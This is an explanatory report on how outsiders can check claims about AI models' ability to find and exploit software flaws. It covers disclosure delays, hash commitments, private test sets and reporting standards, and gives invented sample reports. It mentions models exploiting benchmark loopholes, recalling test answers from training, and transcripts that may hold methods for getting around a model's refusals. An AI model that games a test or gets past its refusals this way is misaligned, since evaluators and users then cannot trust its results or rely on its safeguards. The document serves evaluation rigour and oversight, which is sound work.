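To let everyone check an exploit, its developers would have to publish the working code, which anyone could then use against unpatched systems. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic had found, so immediate publication would have put many people at risk. Several methods reduce this conflict, and each lets outsiders check a different part of the claim.

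**Delayed release** is the usual method. Anthropic gives the maintainer 90 days to fix a flaw and allows another 45 before publishing the technical details. It published *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (2026) in March, after Mozilla had fixed the flaw, and readers could then study how the attack worked. But a claim has the most influence when it first appears, months before readers can examine the evidence.

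The 45 days aren't a strict minimum. The October post came out 12 days after the date The Hacker News gives for the Linux fix. Mynavi News reports that the fix was at different stages in different versions of Linux, so some readers of the post may still have been vulnerable.

The June study weakens the case for long delays, though it also makes early publication look riskier. If a model can turn a public fix into an exploit within hours, keeping the exploit secret gives little protection from an attacker with such a model. Secrecy still protects users from the many attackers who don't have one, and from those who would rather copy code than pay to generate it.

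**Cryptographic commitments** let a developer prove later that it had a document on a certain date. The developer runs the document through a hash function, which produces a short string of digits and letters, and publishes only the string. Nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the document, or find another document that produces the same string. When the developer later publishes the document, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string.

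Carlini and colleagues published 15 such strings for flaws and exploits they couldn't yet describe. They promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, so the deadline for any flaw reported on the day of the post was 20 August 2026. They acknowledge that until a document is revealed, its string proves nothing about the contents, since the file could be empty. Even after publication, the string proves only that Anthropic had the document, not that a model wrote it or how many attempts that took.

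These strings could help show whether the April and October posts credit different models with the same attacks. Two of the strings cover a way past a smartphone's lock screen and a remote attack that crashes an operating system, which the April post credits to Mythos Preview. The October post describes one attack of each kind but credits an unreleased research model. The attacks may be different, but if the committed documents describe the same ones, Anthropic would need to explain which model did the work.

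Developers could make commitments more useful by hashing the plan of a trial before it starts and the full set of transcripts, including failed runs, when it ends. Months later, a reviewer could confirm that nobody had edited the record or removed failed runs after the hashing, but could not detect extra trials run in secret.

**Restricted access** opens the model to selected people while keeping it from the public. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how Anthropic merged two earlier programmes into three levels of access for security work. According to Mynavi News, approved users can get Mythos 5.1, but the model behind the October attacks remained internal. Approved users can choose their own targets and count their own attempts, which is an advantage over reading a developer's report. But Anthropic decides who gets access, and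 a researcher who depends on keeping it may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company.

**Private test sets** keep the tasks secret rather than the model. AISI and Irregular use private hacking tasks, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. In December, Anthropic showed how serious a problem such exposure can be. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes tests on logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for 21 publicly known bugs, with three runs per bug.

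The team asked each model about the bugs without showing it any code. Opus 5 and later models recalled at least eight of the ten bugs disclosed up to 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed after that. The team also asked about invented bugs to measure how often a model falsely reported recalling one. Sonnet 5 appeared to recall three of the real bugs, but it reported recalling invented ones about as often.

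When it had only the source code, Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs. It found 10 of the 12 that at least one model had recalled and five of the nine that none had. Memory may have helped, but with so few bugs the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.33). The five bugs that no model had recalled are better evidence of skill, though a model may use something from its training that it can't recall when asked.

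A private set avoids much of this problem, but outsiders can't check it for faulty tasks, and public benchmarks have needed many repairs. An institute could publish some of its tasks as examples, let outside experts inspect the rest in confidence, and release old tasks when it replaces them. It could also use flaws disclosed after a model's training ended, but it would need newer ones for the next model.

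### Objections and replies

Root.cz, a Czech technology site, objects to the October report because Anthropic published its own results, the model isn't public, and there is no evidence that anyone independent has repeated the work. Anthropic also sells these models and recommends them to defenders in the same reports. Carlini and colleagues had answered a similar concern in April, accepting that some of their claims were hard to verify but arguing that describing unpatched flaws would be irresponsible. They offered the hashes as a way to hold themselves accountable.

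That reply is convincing about the details of the flaws, but it doesn't explain why the totals are missing. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of attempts, the tokens used or the hours of human help, and Anthropic has sometimes published such figures. Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but they warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. Reports of the October attacks should include the same kind of totals.

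Other researchers publish all their messages to the model. The security firm Calif does this in its series *MAD Bugs*, which uses Claude. In one case, Claude first returned five plausible bugs, but they all needed unusual settings or the user's approval. The researcher narrowed the request, doubted the next list too, and asked for a proof of concept. Readers can see where the researcher's judgement changed the direction of the work.

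Some critics suspect that the secrecy is marketing. Hacktron calls the launch of Mythos Preview "theater" but thinks there is some truth to it. Later evidence mostly supports Hacktron's view. Vendors fixed the flaws, AISI found that Mythos Preview could complete a long attack, and Lee and Brumley verified its benchmark results. The main findings about Mythos Preview therefore no longer depend on Anthropic's word alone, but there is still only Anthropic's word for the October model's independence.

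The broadest claim has the weakest support. According to Mynavi News, Anthropic concludes in October that anyone can now develop similar exploits without human intervention. But specialists ran the October project, and they had months to work and a platform built for the purpose. The April report describes engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning, but it doesn't give the number of other engineers who tried and failed. To support the claim, Anthropic could give 50 such engineers the same targets and one night each, and have an outside group count the results.

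## What a report must contain to be checkable

Anthropic left the number of attempts out of its October report, and Hacktron said only that it had "several" failed sessions with Opus 4.8. Readers can't work out such figures afterwards, so researchers have to record them during the work and publish them with the result. Most guidance on reporting AI tests covers other kinds of test, and very little of it is compulsory.

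### What the existing guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is the most detailed reporting standard. It lists 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, which they refined with comments from 23 experts. The criteria cover what the test measures, how the grader works, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model and human experts performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report scores one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. All the information has to be in one document, so readers don't have to search earlier papers.

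STREAM is voluntary, and version 1 applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, but no cyber version seems to have followed. Version 1 also leaves out red-teaming, in which testers probe a system as an attacker would.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed of their time, and all three predated STREAM. Seven criteria went unmet in all three. None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a result that would have disproved its conclusions.

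A test's settings can affect how models compare. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one answer per question. The test's makers later used a harder format that required models to pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden real progress.

NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted broader guidance, NIST AI 800-2. It invited comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* between 30 January and 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who run automated benchmarks. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that it recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not claiming more than the benchmark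 measured. It also warns that automated benchmarks work less well when the task changes over time or when people take part, as people did in Hacktron's work on Chrome.

In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University object that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability. Their own research used five runs per task, which is enough to show that models are inconsistent across a large benchmark but reveals little about any one task.

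In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, NIST AI 200-2. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments, including those of AI agents.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (July 2026) comes from public bodies in nine countries and the EU. It recommends that third-party evaluators, who test models they didn't build, save full logs of the model under test and of any AI judge. They should also record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code and all the settings, including those they tried and dropped. They should label each log so that readers can tell a debugging run from a final one.

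In the companion post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED, Canada's AI safety institute asks evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. The post covers every kind of evaluation, but in general terms.

The nearest thing to a binding rule is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the network's document, the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it reflects the model's ability rather than a fault in the test, such as a leaked answer. It has external validity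 if it also holds outside the test. It is reproducible if repeating the test gives consistent results. The chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, so it doesn't bind an independent researcher who tests someone else's model.

For hacking tests, "consistent" needs a careful definition, because a second researcher could easily see no success in four attempts with the same model without contradicting the first researcher's one in four. A reasonable definition is that the finished exploit works when replayed, and that the success rates of the two sets of attempts differ by no more than chance could explain.

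### Where demonstrations fall

The network's document has no specific rules for exploit demonstrations because it excludes red-teaming, agentic evaluations (tests of models that use tools over many steps) and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices would suit agentic tests too, but it refers readers to other guidance on scaffolds and on isolating test systems. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

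So none of these documents sets out what a researcher should publish after one successful exploit. Hacking contests and bug-reporting programmes have rules for proving that a flaw is real, but judges and maintainers don't need to know how often a model can exploit it.

The closest guidance comes from Kapoor and colleagues, whose open-world evaluations may also consist of a single run. They recommend that testers:

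- state which ability the test measures and what a success would show
- record when, why and how people stepped in
- analyse the logs and publish them
- monitor the agent while it works
- do dry runs first
- report the cost.

Almost every published test of this kind that Kapoor and colleagues surveyed lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs or a report of cost alongside ability. They would count a practical project, such as Anthropic's search for flaws in Firefox, as an evaluation only if someone had systematically and publicly documented the agent's role. Their recommendations, which they call preliminary, don't include stopping rules, replays or the target's defences.

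### A minimum record

The table below combines these requests into one record for a hacking claim. Items marked "Added" come from problems in the cases and studies described so far, not from the guidance.

| What to publish | Who asks for it | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim, and what would disprove it | McCaslin and colleagues; Kapoor and colleagues for the claim | Readers may take "it can" to mean "it usually does" |
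| Model version, provider, settings and safeguards | McCaslin and colleagues; the network | A result for one version or setting may not hold for another |
| Scaffold and prompts, including those tried and dropped | The network | The best of 20 prompts may owe its success to luck |
| Target version and active defences | Added | Many exploits fail once ordinary defences are on |
| Information given to the model | CAISI for rules and internet access; the rest added | A hint can do the hardest part of the work |
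| Human help, by step | Kapoor and colleagues | An expert may have supplied the crucial idea |
| All attempts, exclusions and the stopping rule | McCaslin and colleagues for the number of runs; the rest added | A success rate is meaningless if failures are missing |
| Limit per attempt, and total cost including failures | Kapoor and colleagues for cost; the limit added | Some failures may only show that the budget was too small |
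| Verifier, and how well it works | McCaslin and colleagues; the network; ISED | A faulty check can record failures as successes |
| Transcripts | Kapoor and colleagues; CAISI | Outsiders can look for cheating, hints and technical faults |
| Replay and rerun results | The network for repeated attempts; replays added | A reliable exploit may come from an unreliable model |
| Conflicts of interest | ISED | A company that sells the model gains from an impressive result |
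| What the researcher withheld, and why | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED | Readers can't otherwise tell a secret from an oversight |

The network recommends splitting the tasks in a benchmark into a handful for exploring, most of the rest for tuning the set-up, and a final 20% to 30% that testers don't look at until tuning is finished. The invented researcher can't do this because she has only one server. If she adjusts her prompt until the model takes over that server, the result is weak evidence of how the prompt would work on another. She could tune the prompt on a different practice server, or at least publish every version.

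The record of human help should separate maintenance from guidance, much as Kapoor and colleagues did in their App Store test. In a hacking test, restarting a crashed server is maintenance, while telling the model to give up on one flaw and try another is guidance. A total of 20 hours of help doesn't show how much of it was guidance.

Transcripts can expose problems that nobody suspected at the time of the test. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, which had a loophole involving the history of changes to each project's code. The benchmark's public collection of logs let outsiders later assess how much the loophole had affected published scores. CAISI also learned from other testers' transcripts that they had run the benchmark without internet access, which its own runs had allowed. Testers who can't publish all their transcripts can release a representative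 sample, or at least describe their set-up and how they looked for cheating.

A stopping rule is convincing only if the researcher wrote it down before the first attempt. The network considers it best practice to approve the experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before testing starts. For someone working alone, a dated public note stating the planned number of attempts and the rule for exclusions would provide most of the same assurance.

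### The one-in-four report, rewritten

Even with a small budget, the invented researcher could have published this instead of her original claim that the model can chain exploits to take over a server:

> In one of four attempts, Model X took over a test server by exploiting a flaw in its web application and then a flaw in its operating system. This shows that the model can do so under the conditions below, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often it would succeed (exact 95% interval: 0.6% to 71%). The claim is wrong if the same sequence of exploits fails on a fresh copy of the server or the transcript shows that the model had help. The researcher used the 3 March version of Model X through the developer's paid service, with default settings and normal safeguards. The scaffold gave the model a command line but no internet access. The prompt named the web application and the file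 to fetch, but didn't mention either flaw. Both flaws are public and have patches. The server used memory address randomisation but had no intrusion detection. Each attempt began with a clean server and no memory of earlier attempts, and had a two-hour limit. The researcher planned to stop at the first success or after ten attempts, and excluded none. She had tested the scaffold and prompt once beforehand, on a different server.

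| Attempt | How it ended | Human help | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exploited the web flaw, judged the second flaw unusable and gave up | None | $6 |
| 2 | Exploited the web flaw, then ran out of time | None | $11 |
| 3 | Misidentified the server's software and never recovered | None | $10 |
| 4 | Exploited both flaws and copied the file | None | $8 |

> Before each attempt, a script put a new random secret in the file, and an attempt succeeded only if the model returned that secret. The finished chain worked in all 20 replays (exact 95% interval: 83% to 100%). It failed on a copy of the server with only the web flaw patched, and on another with only the operating-system flaw patched. The researcher has not rerun the model since the fourth attempt. She has withheld nothing, and the scaffold, prompt, exploits and all five transcripts are public, but nobody else has checked them yet. She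 paid for the test herself and has no ties to the developer.

The interval ends at 71% instead of 81% because she planned to stop at the first success. The new version required only the replays, two patched copies of the server and about a page of writing. Its claim is smaller than the original's, but a stranger could check nearly all of it in an afternoon.

A laboratory could afford to find out whether the ability extends to other servers. Suppose it developed the model and ran a larger trial:

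> Model X succeeded in 24 of 100 attempts to take over test servers by exploiting two flaws in sequence, with two attempts at each of 50 servers. It took over nine servers twice and six once. The 95% interval for the success rate, allowing for the grouping of attempts by server, is 15% to 36%. The laboratory had committed in advance to claiming a repeatable ability only if the whole interval was above 10%. All the flaws became public after the model's training data ended. The servers had standard defences, but nobody was watching for intruders. The laboratory tried 12 prompts on 20 other servers and kept the best one, which named the application to attack and the file to fetch. It tested a fixed version of the model, with safeguards off, and limited each attempt to 20 million tokens. Nobody helped the model during an attempt. The 100 attempts cost $900, or about $38 per success, and building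 the servers took three engineers a month. The model returned the secret in 26 attempts, but in two it used an old password instead of the second flaw, so these count as failures. None of 50 attempts on fully patched servers succeeded. Outages ended three other attempts, which the laboratory replaced under a rule in its plan. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate to 23%. Of the 24 successful chains, 21 worked in at least nine of ten replays. The laboratory sells access to Model X. It has published its plan, the scaffold, the final prompt, and five example servers with their transcripts. It has withheld the other servers to keep them out of training data. An outside institute received all the material and confirms the counts in a signed statement. The institute also made 20 attempts, of which five succeeded.

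The interval is a little wider than the 17% to 33% that 100 independent attempts would have given, because two attempts at the same server tend to have the same result. The laboratory can make a claim about success rates on servers like these, which the lone researcher can't. But outsiders can check more of her report than of the laboratory's, because they have to rely on the institute for most of the laboratory's evidence. Neither report shows that the model could attack a network with people defending it.

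### Cost, misuse and box-ticking

Few people will want to fill in a 13-part record for a blog post, but most parts are short. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their standard and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Setting up a test properly takes longer. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight hours and $50 preparing the environment for their App Store test.

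The network doesn't say which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritise. Such an evaluator could sensibly start by recording what nobody can recover later, namely the number of attempts, the prompts, the transcripts and the human help. Other people can replay the exploit at any time and rerun the model for as long as its developer offers it. France's AI evaluation institute, in advice that AISI summarises, recommends first working out what decision the test will inform, then starting with light testing. A company that may restrict a model because of a result needs more evidence than a curious reader does. ISED also thinks the amount of disclosure should depend on the system's risk and potential impact.

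Transcripts probably take the most work to publish. Kapoor and colleagues note that transcripts of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and someone has to check them for passwords and other people's data before publishing them. A researcher who can't check them all could publish the successful run and a random sample of the failures, and share the rest on request.

Transcripts and prompts also carry most of the misuse risk. They may contain a working exploit for an unpatched flaw, which calls for the delays and commitments that Anthropic used. They may also contain a way around a model's refusals, which a software patch won't fix. ISED warns that publishing such methods would give attackers step-by-step instructions. It suggests publishing one version of the results, giving a fuller one to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and sending the details of any weaknesses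 to the developer. McCaslin and colleagues don't penalise a report for leaving out sensitive details if an independent body has received them and provides a statement about them.

A lone researcher who doesn't know anyone at a government institute could ask the software's maintainer, or another researcher with no stake in the result, to examine what she has withheld and sign a short statement. This is weaker evidence than an institute's confirmation, but much better than her word alone.

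A checklist can also become a substitute for careful work. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that NIST has applied Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure can stop being useful once people aim for it, to AI evaluation. Researchers could fill in every part of the record with vague answers, and a company could advertise full marks for a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report on a highly flawed test can meet their whole standard, because they grade only the reporting. To make empty answers harder, they replaced vague questions with specific ones, such as whether someone independent had reviewed the answer key. Grading still took judgement. Reed and colleagues had two people assess most of the tests separately and settled a few disagreements by majority vote. ISED also thinks rigid rules may encourage gaming.

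These are good reasons not to turn the record into a score. The record should give readers enough information to find a test's weaknesses, and "not recorded" is more useful for that than a vague answer. Readers can also check one part of the record against another, as Erdem did when he found from his logs that Claude's supposed refusals were outages. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist addresses the separate question of whether the task and the grader are sound.
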